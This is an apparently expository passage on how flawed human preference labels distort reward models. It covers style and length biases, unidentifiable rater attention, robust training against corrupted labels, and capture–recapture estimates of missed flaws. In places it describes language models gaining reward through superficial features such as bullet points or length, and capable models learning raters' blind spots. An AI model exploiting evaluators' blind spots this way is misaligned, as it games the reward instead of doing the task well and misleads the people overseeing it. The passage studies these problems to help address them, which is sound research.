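A cleaner test would have one rater compare several answers to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, includes a similar test of AI judges. Their verdicts on three answers to one question formed a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Differences between people or prompts can't explain those circles, but chance might. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a circle 25% of the time, so these rates alone don't refute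 the Bradley–Terry model. Estimating the log odds would require repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

Developers have treated cycles in opposite ways. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) regards them as real preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its reward model adds a cyclic part to the usual scores, and it did better than Bradley–Terry on a standard test of reward models, by 1.23% when built on the small model Gemma-2B-it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead treats cycles as inconsistent labels. It corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict a reward model that its developers check against human-verified data.

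If uneven attention is the cause, neither treatment necessarily recovers quality. In the three-answer example, splitting off the cyclic part leaves the same scores that put B first. Correcting wrong majorities would change nothing, because no majority is wrong. A more cautious response is to treat the misfit as a warning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses the cyclic remainder as one of four checks on rankings from AI judges, and advises against taking a ranking as the true order if the misfit persists.

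### Defaults that behave like scores

Some defaults pass the cycle test perfectly. Suppose raters like bullet points, and this liking adds a fixed bonus b to an answer in every comparison. The default for a pair is then b_i − b_j, and if β is the same everywhere,

log odds = (βv_i + b_i) − (βv_j + b_j)

If raters pay equal attention β to every comparison, their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer scores βv + b, where v is its quality and b is the bonus raters give it for features such as bullet points. Differences in bonus sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, just as differences in quality do, so the model fits exactly and the reward model learns the raters' liking for bullet points as part of the reward.

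Let β be 0.5, and let A, B and C again have qualities 2, 1 and 0. Only B uses bullet points, which earn a bonus of 0.8. The fitted scores are 1.0 for A, 1.3 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. The order of A and B flips whenever the bonus exceeds β times their quality difference, so when attention is low, even a mild liking for bullet points can put the worse answer first. At β = 1, A would stay ahead. A language model trained on these scores can gain as much by adding bullet points as by improving a plain answer's quality by 1.6 points.

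### Correcting for length and style

If the developer can measure the feature behind the bonus, a correction is possible. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds = s_i − s_j + γ × (style difference)

Here s is a model's score after the correction, and γ is the effect of style on the vote. The regression can estimate both because the same model writes longer answers in some comparisons than in others. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone, and length still had the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.238, while no other feature's coefficient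 exceeded 0.043 in absolute value.

This method replaces the assumption of no defaults with the assumption that, for a given pair of models, differences in style aren't correlated with differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. Writing out the steps of a solution can make an answer both longer and better. γ then includes some of the benefit of the better reasoning, and the correction removes it.

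Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how hard it can be to say which features are superficial. On the company's chat platform, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with more careful thought, but says unmeasured factors could also explain the pattern. Correcting for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking improved its answers, the correction partly penalized the model for quality.

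Using a single γ for every kind of question is another assumption. LMArena found that style effects in its text conversations were fairly stable over time. But an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style affected votes on search answers differently, and the site went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry for the search leaderboard.

Developers make similar corrections inside reward models. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) explicitly assumes that the reward is the sum of a quality part and a part proportional to length. Such corrections don't always carry over to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), applying a length correction outside the data it came from raised one model's correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias can also push training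 towards others, such as favoring answers that agree with the user, and that penalizing length everywhere can remove useful content.

Even a perfect style correction changes only η, so β stays low in cases like the medicine example, where few raters notice the misplaced decimal point.

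## What if similar answers have similar quality?

A developer who gives up the assumption of equal attention might still assume smoothness, which means that a small change in an answer makes only a small change in how often flaws occur and how often raters notice them. For example, answers of 400 and 410 words to similar questions probably contain flaws about equally often, and raters probably notice about the same share of them. Smoothness helps when data are scarce, because the developer can estimate the flag rate at 400 words partly from slightly shorter and longer answers. It helps much less with separating the flaw rate from the noticing rate.

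### Two smooth curves

Let f(x) be the flaw rate among answers of length x, and n(x) the noticing rate. The flags reveal only the product f(x)n(x). But for any positive function h(x),

f(x)n(x) = [f(x)h(x)] × [n(x)/h(x)]

If h changes gradually, the new flaw rate and the new noticing rate in the brackets are as good as the old ones. The only other restriction is that neither may exceed 100%. Suppose the flag rate is 10% for answers of 200 words, 15% at 600 words and 20% at 1,000 words. All of these explanations fit:

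| Explanation | Flaw rate at 200, 600 and 1,000 words | Noticing rate at the same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers have more flaws | 20%, 30%, 40% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Length makes no difference to flaws | 40%, 40%, 40% | 25%, 37.5%, 50% |
| Longer answers have fewer flaws | 40%, 30%, 20% | 25%, 50%, 100% |

Although every curve here is smooth, the developer still can't tell whether longer answers are better or worse. The comparison model has the same problem even without defaults, because gently stretching the quality scale and lowering β to match doesn't change any votes.

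### A sharp drop in attention

Smoothness becomes informative when only one of the two rates has it. Suppose the rating interface shows answers of up to 500 words in full but collapses longer ones to a short preview, which raters must click to expand. Many raters don't click. The flag rate is 18% just below 500 words and 6% just above. If the flaw rate changes gradually with length, it is practically the same on both sides of the cut, so it cancels:

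flag rate above / flag rate below = noticing rate above / noticing rate below = 1/3

Raters therefore notice a third as many flaws in the collapsed answers, but the absolute rates remain unknown. The noticing rate could fall from 60% to 20% if 30% of answers have flaws, or from 90% to 30% if 20% do. The developer can still conclude that at least about 18% of answers just above the cut have flaws, because at least 18% of those just below it do. The flags on the longer answers alone would imply a minimum of only 6%.

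The break doesn't have to be perfectly sharp. If the developer is confident that the flaw rate changes by at most a tenth between 400 and 600 words, and the flag rate halves over that range, then the noticing rate must have fallen by between 44% and 55%. The reverse also works. If a language model's arithmetic suddenly gets worse above a certain digit count, while raters' attention changes only gradually, the jump in flags gives the ratio of the flaw rates on either side of that digit count.

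The ratio can mislead if the flaw rate also jumps at the cut. A language model that has learned to stay under 500 words may exceed the limit mainly on hard questions, where it makes more mistakes. An unusually large number of answers just below 500 words would be a warning sign. The ratio also applies only near the cut, so it is of little use for answers of 2,000 words. Deliberately changing what raters pay attention to can avoid both problems.

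### Letting a curve set the level

Assuming the exact shape of a curve can supply the missing absolute level. Ecologists have argued about this for more than a decade, because their surveys involve the same multiplication. An observer records a species at a site only if the species lives there and the observer detects it:

share of sites with a sighting = share of sites occupied × detection rate

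Stoudt (2020) gives the extreme case in *A Statistical Investigation of Species Distribution Models and Communication of Statistics*. A species that lives at half of the sites and is always noticed produces the same records as one that lives at every site and is noticed half the time. The usual remedy is to visit each site several times.

Ahmed, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models*, trace the dispute to a 2012 paper by Lele and colleagues, which argued that a single visit can be enough. The method requires that the factors that affect detection, such as the weather, differ from those that affect where the species lives. It also assumes a particular curve for each rate, usually the logistic, the S-shaped curve behind the Bradley–Terry model.

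To see how the curve sets the level for raters, suppose the noticing rate falls as a rater gets tired and the flaw rate doesn't depend on tiredness.

| Rater | Flag rate | Noticing rate if 30% of answers have a flaw | Noticing rate if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 26.4% | 88% | 44% |
| Halfway through the day | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| At the end of the day | 3.6% | 12% | 6% |

Raters can produce the same flags whether 30% or 60% of answers have a flaw. In the first case, the noticing rates are 88%, 50% and 12%, which lie on an ordinary logistic curve that climbs towards 100%. In the second, they are 44%, 25% and 6%, which lie on the same curve at half the height, because even the freshest rater can notice only half of the flaws. A developer who assumes the ordinary curve will conclude that 30% of answers have a flaw even if the true figure is 60%, and more data will make that estimate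 look more precise.

*Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (2015) raised this objection to the single-visit method. It showed that, with some curves, the data cannot determine absolute numbers of animals, so the method works only if the ecologist already knows which type of curve is right.

Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, conceded the mathematical point and wrote that the papers on the single-visit method should have stated the condition that no two curves in the family may be multiples of each other. Exponential curves break this condition, because doubling e^(a + bx) gives another exponential curve with a larger a. Logistic curves with an unknown ceiling also break it. Ordinary logistic curves satisfy it, and only one of the two rates has to follow a curve that does. Sólymos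 and Lele also accepted that the estimates are biased if the true detection curve has a ceiling below 100%. They added that estimating occupancy from single visits is "extremely difficult" even when the condition holds, because a yes-or-no record contains so little information.

They did not concede that this matters much in practice. They argued that every statistical method depends on assumptions nobody can fully check, and said they knew of no published study that preferred an exponential or scaled curve for detection. The lack of such studies seems a weak defence, because ecologists' choice of curve may have more to do with habit and software than with how detection works. Sólymos and Lele themselves described a plausible reason for a ceiling, which is that some birds don't sing during a survey, so an observer who relies on song can't detect them. They replied that such a ceiling would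 probably vary with the surroundings, and that the method can then still work if the ceiling or the rest of the detection curve meets their condition. A fixed ceiling is easy to imagine with raters, since someone who doesn't know the usual dose of a medicine will miss a misplaced decimal point however fresh they are.

In a rejoinder, *On assumptions behind estimates of abundance from counts at multiple sites*, Knape and Korner-Nievergelt (2016) showed that the problem also arises with some curves that run from 0 to 100%. They concluded that single-visit counts contain "essentially no information about absolute abundance" and called for more direct data on detection. The two sides partly agree on that last point, since Sólymos and Lele suggest recording distances to the animals at some sites to find out whether there is a ceiling.

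Stoudt, with Perry de Valpine and William Fithian, later tested what happens when the assumed curve is wrong. They simulated surveys in which occupancy and detection rates both followed straight lines, then fitted either logistic curves or very flexible ones. They gave the single-visit surveys twice as many sites to keep the amount of data equal. With two visits per site, the logistic curves were reasonably close to the truth, and the flexible curves converged on it as the data grew. With one visit, even the largest samples determined only the shape of each curve, not its height. Some estimates put occupancy at 100% where the true maximum was below 80%, and detection at 100% where the true maximum was about 50%. Stoudt calls the single-visit result "identifiability by fiat". Standard measures of fit can't detect the error, because the right and wrong explanations predict the same records.

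A statistical package may still report a number for the level. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) discusses data that consist only of sightings, with no record of where observers looked and found nothing. Such data can be used to estimate where a species is relatively common, but not how many animals there are. One popular model estimates the total anyway, but its estimate equals the number of sightings in the dataset. Treating that estimate as the number of animals is the same mistake as treating the number of flaws raters flagged as the number an answer contains.

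Distance sampling, in which observers record how far away each animal was, offers an example of a better source of the level. *A foundation for the distance sampling methodology* (2025) proves that these data can determine the number of animals without an assumed detection curve. The method usually relies on observers detecting every animal right beside their path. If they count 40 animals in the nearest strip and 10 in an equally wide strip farther away, and animals are equally common in both, they must have missed 30 in the far strip. The equivalent for raters would be a group of answers in which they are sure to notice every flaw, plus a reason to think that flaws are just as common in the other answers.

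Recent work in ecology again assumes smoothness, using nearby sites as partial substitutes for repeat visits. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (Luza, Alard and Barraquand, 2025) builds on simulations by Doser and Stoudt, in which the estimates no longer depended on the exact curve once observers revisited 10% of the sites. In the paper's new simulations, the approach worked well when the number of visits varied widely, and even when the same factor affected both occupancy and detection. But when visits clustered in certain places and seasons and left large gaps, the model overestimated occupancy, including in areas with plenty of data. Around Bordeaux, observers recorded the common blue butterfly in 24% of the squares they visited in an average year. The model estimated the true share at 51%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 71%.

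### When neighbours can correct a label

Similar answers can also help a reward model correct individual raters' mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study when a model (the student) can become more accurate than the source of its training labels (the teacher). Their teachers are crude rules or weaker AI models, but a rater who misses flaws is also a teacher in this sense, and the reward model is the student.

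Among answers that contain a flaw, the rater misses a share α, which is one minus the noticing rate. The theory starts by giving each answer x a neighbourhood N(x), for example all its fluent paraphrases. The choice of neighbourhood matters a great deal. A measure based on spelling would make answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg close neighbours, because they differ by a single character, even if one is correct and the other dangerous. Paraphrases that keep the dose would be better neighbours.

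A student is robust at an answer if it gives that answer and all its neighbours the same label. (Lang and colleagues also prove a version in which it only has to agree on most neighbours.) The remaining condition is expansion, which requires flagged answers to have enough missed answers as neighbours. Let G be the flawed answers that the rater flagged and M the flawed answers that the rater missed. For a constant c, every large enough set U of flagged answers must satisfy

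P(N(U) | M) > c × P(U | G)

If U contains 80% of the flagged answers and c is 0.9, then more than 72% of the missed answers must have a neighbour in U. The condition only has to hold for sets the student could produce by being both correct and robust on them. If the student correctly labels the answers in U as flawed and is robust there, it must also label the missed answers next to them as flawed.

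Write ρ for the share of these answers at which the student is not robust, and d for the share on which it disagrees with the rater. If α is below one half, and ρ and d are not too large, then

student's error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × ρ + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Suppose the rater misses 30% of flaws, the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the rater on 30% of the answers, and c is just under 1. The bound is then just over 15%, half the rater's error rate. Without expansion, the best guarantee would be d + α, or 60%.

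The formula also shows why the student must be unable to fit the rater's mistakes. A student that copied every label would have d = 0 and a true error of 30%. If it were also robust everywhere, the bound would be about −15%, which is impossible, so no such student can exist when expansion holds. Copying the labels means treating a missed answer differently from its flagged neighbours, which makes the student not robust. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that calls a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this teacher perfectly, mistakes included, by putting all its weight on those two words.

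Their experiment applied this rule to IMDb film reviews. SentenceBERT, a language model, converted each review into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The student was a simple classifier that took these numbers as input. The neighbours were machine-written paraphrases.

| True label of the review | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
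|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, as the bound suggested. This is encouraging for the theory, but it covers only one task and one very crude teacher. Lang and colleagues also estimated c with a shortcut, because finding the worst case exactly would take too much computation.

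### Scattered misses and blind spots

Suppose a thousand answers each have a wrong date in a table, and raters miss the error 30% of the time at random. They flag 700 answers and pass 300. The 300 don't differ systematically from the 700, so a student model that treats similar answers alike will learn the majority label and mark all thousand as flawed.

Now suppose another thousand answers cite a study that doesn't exist. The citations look genuine, and raters miss every one. Each answer is then surrounded by similar answers that raters also passed, so smoothness makes the student more confident in the wrong label. More data from the same raters would only increase that confidence.

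Average accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose 90% of flawed answers have the first kind of flaw and 10% have invented citations. The raters miss 37% of all flaws. A student that corrects all the raters' scattered mistakes misses only 10%, but it still misses every invented citation.

Even the correction for the wrong dates rests on an assumption about quality. Raters would also flag 700 answers if only those 700 had a wrong date and raters noticed every one. Siding with the majority is right only if similar answers are either all flawed or all sound. This assumption is much stronger than assuming that the flaw rate changes gradually, and it lets the theory avoid the ambiguity between the two smooth curves.

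A more capable student may also be worse at ignoring raters' mistakes. If raters consistently miss the same kind of flaw, a capable enough student can learn that pattern, as the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues does. Random misses are hard to learn because nothing in the answer predicts them.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory and suggest how a student might learn about flaws that its teacher can't see. They distinguish easy patterns, which the teacher can use, from hard ones, which only the student can use. The student learns the hard patterns from items that contain both. For example, some answers with invented citations might also contain glaring arithmetic errors. Raters flag them for the arithmetic, and the student can learn that the citations are a bad sign too. In their tests, which used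 weaker models and combinations of simple rules as teachers, the student's gains tracked the share of items with both kinds of pattern. With very few of these items, the student may fail to learn the hard pattern and even get worse at the easy one.

This helps less with a complete blind spot than it first seems to. The arithmetic error alone explains why raters flagged the answers with both flaws, and the student learns that invented citations are fine from every answer that has no other flaw. Shin and colleagues deal with this partly by finding the items on which the teacher has low confidence, but a rater who doesn't suspect that a citation is invented has no reason to feel unsure.

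### Do preference data meet these conditions?

The evidence is thin, since neither Lang and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues tested their theory on people's comparisons of AI answers. The bound also requires raters to notice more than half of the flaws, and the people checking summaries in the experiment that Casper and colleagues cite did not. Raters may do better on other tasks. A student might still correct some mistakes where the theorem doesn't apply, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

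Lang and colleagues prove that a developer can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but the developer must know which labels in the sample are wrong. The preference labels don't contain that information, so experts would have to recheck some of the answers thoroughly. For each flaw the raters missed, the developer could then check whether they caught the same flaw in similar answers. If they caught it in many of them, a robust student could correct the error. But if the experts miss the same flaws as the raters, those flaws won't be marked in the sample, and the estimate of c will be too high.

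## What if rater mistakes are rare?

A developer who doubts the smoothness assumption might assume sparsity instead: most labels are right and a few are badly wrong. A rater might misread a question, click the wrong answer or sabotage the training. In the comparison model, this means setting β to 1 everywhere and η to zero in all but a few comparisons, where it can be large. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which comparisons those are. If the other labels agree on a set of scores, the bad ones should stand out.

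### A correction for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, build a training method called R3M on this assumption. It adds a correction δ to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a separate value for every label:

log odds of the rater's choice = r_chosen − r_rejected + δ

Without a penalty on corrections, any scores would fit any labels. R3M therefore adds λ|δ| to the loss for each label, where δ is that label's correction. Penalizing the absolute value tends to leave most corrections at exactly zero, whereas penalizing the square would spread small corrections over all the labels.

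Training alternates between two steps. The method first holds the scores fixed and computes the best correction for each label, which is

δ = ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected)

or zero if this comes out negative. It then holds the corrections fixed, adjusts the reward model slightly to reduce the loss, and starts again.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and a rater chose an answer that the reward model scores three points below its rival. The Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a 5% chance. R3M's correction adds 1.6 to the score difference, which raises the chance to 20%. A label gets a correction only if the model gives the rater's choice a chance below 1 − λ. The correction also limits a label's influence on the scores to at most λ, whereas in ordinary training the influence of a very surprising label is close to 1. Lowering λ to 0.2 would reduce the influence of bad labels much more, but R3M would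 then correct every choice with a predicted chance below 80%, including ordinary close calls.

A correction therefore marks a label the model had given a low probability, and such a label can be right. Suppose the answer with the misplaced decimal point is also better written, and nine out of ten raters prefer it. Once the model has learned this preference, it corrects the label of the tenth rater, who noticed the error.

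Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the score differences is at most proportional to

(number of wrong labels + number of scores to learn) / number of labels

The share of wrong labels shrinks towards zero only if wrong labels grow more slowly than the data. If 10,000 labels include 100 wrong ones, a million labels might include 1,000, and the share would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A fixed group of saboteurs could fit this pattern. Ordinary raters probably don't, because they will keep missing about the same share of flaws, so a hundred times as many labels will contain about a hundred times as many mistakes.

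The theorem's guarantee is also really about ordinary training rather than the corrections. It uses a penalty that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that level, raising δ always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the rest of the loss, so every correction is zero and R3M reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training with a limit on the size of the scores. This agrees with the earlier *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which found that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting stays accurate with a small number of arbitrarily corrupted comparisons.

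### Dropping the least likely labels

Another approach is to remove suspicious labels. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that the developer knows an upper limit ε on the share of corrupted comparisons. If ε is 5%, their method looks for the combination of scores and 95% of comparisons that makes the raters' choices in those comparisons most likely.

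Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method alternates here too. It fits the scores, drops the 5% of labels least likely under those scores, refits on the rest, and then goes back to the full set to choose again which 5% to drop. It stops when a round brings almost no improvement, which may happen before it has found the best subset. Because an attacker may also have tampered with the answers, the method first filters out comparisons with unusual features.

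The guarantee for this method requires good coverage, meaning that the comparisons vary enough in every feature that affects the reward. If only a few comparisons involve some feature, a few bad labels can decide how much that feature counts. Mandal and colleagues measure coverage by ξ and require it to be at least 5ε. The remaining error in the scores then grows roughly in proportion to ε/ξ. They also prove weaker guarantees for data with poorer coverage. So far they have tested the approach only in a simulated grid world, not on language models.

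### Four answers and six comparisons

Suppose answers A, B, C and D have qualities 3, 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare all six pairs so often that the log odds are known exactly. The developer gives each pair its own correction and looks for the scores that need the smallest total correction. This is a simplified version of R3M, which corrects individual labels.

| Comparison | Correct log odds | One comparison corrupted | D overrated by 4 everywhere |
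|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A over D | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C over D | 1 | 1 | −3 |

When only the comparison of A with D is corrupted, the true scores need one correction of 4. Moving the scores of A and D closer together to fit that comparison better causes misfits on two other routes between them, one through B and one through C. Each point taken off that correction adds at least two points of correction elsewhere, so the true scores need the smallest total correction and the method recovers them. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not recover the true scores. It gives A and B equal scores, because they now win equally often, and C and D equal scores for the same reason.

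When every comparison overrates D by 4, fitting the true scores takes three corrections of 4, or 12 in total. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 4 fit all six log odds exactly, so the method corrects nothing and ranks D, the worst answer, first. The error behaves like the fixed bonus for bullet points, which also passed the cycle test.

### One answer in a hundred

The same problem occurs when mistakes are much rarer than in the four-answer example, where half of the comparisons are wrong. With 100 answers, each with its own score, there are 4,950 pairs, and each answer appears in 99 of them, or 2%. If raters overrate one answer by 4 in all 99, raising its score by 4 again explains all the comparisons. Trimming with ε set to 2% also fails, because the inflated score makes those 99 comparisons as likely as any others, so there is no basis for dropping them.

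The method can fail even if raters don't overrate the answer every time. If they overrate it in 49 of its 99 comparisons, the smallest total correction still gives the true scores. At 50 it doesn't, because correcting the 49 accurate comparisons then takes a smaller total correction than correcting the 50 bad ones. Those 50 are about 1% of all comparisons. If 99 mistakes were scattered over the whole set instead, each answer would have about two bad comparisons out of 99, and the method would easily find them. So mistakes must be both rare and scattered enough that most comparisons of each answer are right.

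This doesn't contradict the published theorems. The one from Bukharin and colleagues limits an error averaged over comparisons. In the example, the score difference is wrong by 4 in 2% of comparisons, so the average squared error is only 0.32. With 1,000 answers and still one overrated, the average would fall to 0.03, but that answer's score would still be four points too high. Training pushes a language model towards the highest scores, so an overrated answer matters far more than its share of the comparisons suggests. The theorem's constant is also so large that, for mistakes of up to 4 points in 2% of the labels, the bound allows an average squared error of more than 1,000.

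The example fails Mandal and colleagues' coverage condition. With separate scores for 100 answers, ξ is about 0.02, while 5ε is 0.10. Adding answers wouldn't help, because ξ shrinks along with the share of comparisons that involve any one answer. The condition allows at most 20 corrupted comparisons out of 4,950, which is fewer than half of the comparisons that involve any one answer.

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) explicitly requires mistakes to be scattered. It arranges the comparisons in a grid, with a row and a column for each answer, and splits the grid into a part that follows from scores and a mostly zero part that contains the corruption. Its guarantee limits the number of corrupted entries in every row and column. If raters overrate an answer in every comparison, its whole row is corrupted, which breaks the condition however many other answers there are. For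 the Bradley–Terry model, the limit is less than one corrupted comparison per 1,024 answers in each row, so with 100 answers the theorem covers no corruption, although the method handled much more in experiments.

Real reward models compute scores from the text of answers, so they can't raise one answer's score by four points without affecting the scores of similar answers. This helps if raters overrated a single answer by accident and judged similar ones correctly, but not if they overrate every answer with a recognizable feature, such as bullet points, because the model can learn to reward that feature. If a dataset has only two answers per prompt, a comparison can only be checked against similar comparisons on other prompts.

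### Judging a state from somewhere else

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues allows any pattern of corruption. They also consider an agent that knows that at most q states give a corrupt reward, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. They make the task easier still by letting the agent move freely, stay in any state, and find plenty of states with a high true reward.

An agent can do very badly even when only a few states are corrupt. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, but the true rewards of the highest and lowest states are swapped. An agent that maximizes observed reward settles in the state that appears to be worth 1 and loses 0.99 at every step, almost the worst possible result. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize true reward can do equally badly, because it also prefers some state based on the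 observed rewards, and for almost any prior, that state is corrupt in some possible world.

Everitt and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent learning about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, no other observation corrects the error. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower could be dry and in the kitchen when it learns how good standing in the shower is, for example from a person's careful evaluation.

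Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent receives reports about both states from each. Both states report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. An ordinary agent receives a report only about the state it is in, so it has one report that the first state is worth 0 and one that the second is worth 1. Either report could be corrupt, or neither, which leaves three possibilities for the true rewards.

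If at most q places can be wrong, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. With q = 2, five places are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three agree.

This works because the error depends on where the agent observes from. A developer could use the same idea by showing raters an answer in three formats, one of which might cut off a table. But an answer with an invented citation may look fine in every format, and then all the reports give the same wrong value. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgments probably need different assumptions. In the four-answer example, comparing D with more answers doesn't provide an independent check on D, because the same error affects every comparison that includes D.

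### Are real mistakes few and scattered?

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels with artificial mistakes. On average, it did better than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though the results often overlapped. The most revealing test flipped the labels with the largest true differences. When it flipped about 6% of them, the HalfCheetah robot earned 94% of the reward it would have earned with the true reward function if it was trained the ordinary way, and 90% if it was trained with R3M. When it flipped about 25%, the robot earned 9% with ordinary training and 21% with R3M, so R3M helped but left most of the damage in place.

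They then applied the idea to two sets of real human preferences, using a version that trains the language model without a separate reward model. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results. In dialogue, the trained model beat its starting version 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the same method without corrections. In summarization, the figures were 62% and 58%. The method corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels, and Claude agreed with the corrected labels less often than with the others.

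These results suggest that both datasets contain some bad labels that the method can find. The true share of wrong labels may differ from 1.2% or 10.8%, because those figures depend on the penalty and leave out any mistake the model has learned to predict. An AI judge may also miss flaws that the raters missed.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for mistakes by checking whether each person gave similar items similar scores. They used two datasets with hundred-point scales: PRISM, in which people rate AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. They used an automatic similarity measure to find identical or closely related items rated by the same person, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent.

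In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 such pairs of ratings were inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis, but a check with the same similarity threshold found 55% of almost 44,000, so the exact rate is unclear. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A gap of 15 points would not always change which of two answers someone prefers, and some of the related PluriHarms prompts did differ in harmfulness. People rated the clearly more harmful of two prompts at least 15 points lower in 8% of the cases where this was possible, and that error is a closer equivalent of a wrong preference label.

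To find out whether a few careless people were responsible, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings are as scattered within a theme as they are overall. Most people averaged below 1, and the averages formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics, personality measures and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in these averages, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

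This counts against the idea that a small group of bad raters causes most of the trouble, but the ratio is a rough measure. Prompts on the same theme can differ in harmfulness, and a careful rater who gives one 20 and another 90 will have a high ratio for good reason. Mistakes could also be rare among labels even if every rater makes some, but how often raters contradict themselves makes such rarity doubtful, at least for judgments of harm.

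The PluriHarms ratings also give a small test of whether mistakes are scattered, because three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% did, but the differences largely cancelled out, leaving average scores of 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and the averages were 80 and 65. In that pair, the wording shifted people's scores in the same direction, so averaging over more raters would not remove the difference. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is.

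Checks of this kind can't find a flaw that a rater overlooks every time, because the rater's scores will still agree with one another.

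## How many independent raters would be enough?

A flaw that one rater always overlooks may be obvious to another. If two raters read the same answers and make their mistakes independently, the overlap between the flaws they flag can indicate how many both missed.

### Two readers and an overlap

Ann and Ben read the same 1,000 answers, 300 of which have a flaw. Ann flags 180 answers, Ben flags 150, and 90 answers get a flag from both. The developer sees only the flags but knows that neither reader raises false alarms. Ben's 150 flagged answers are therefore all flawed, and Ann found 90 of them, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all flawed answers, her 180 flags imply a total of

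180 × 150 / 90 = 300

By the same reasoning, Ben's noticing rate is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Together they found 240 flawed answers, so both missed the other 60. With Ann's flags alone, the flaw rate could have been anything from 18% to 100%.

Biologists count animals this way and call the method capture–recapture. For example, they might mark and release 180 fish, then catch 150 a week later and find marks on 90. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) calls the formula by its usual name, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator.

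*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the method's classic assumptions: the population stays the same between samples, records are matched to individuals correctly, one capture doesn't affect another, and every individual has the same nonzero chance of capture. A developer can arrange most of this for raters by giving them identical answers and hiding their flags from each other, but nobody can make all flaws equally easy to notice.

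Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to a review of the first ten years of research (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults shows whether another round is worthwhile. Results have been mixed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared the estimates with data from actual inspections and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low.

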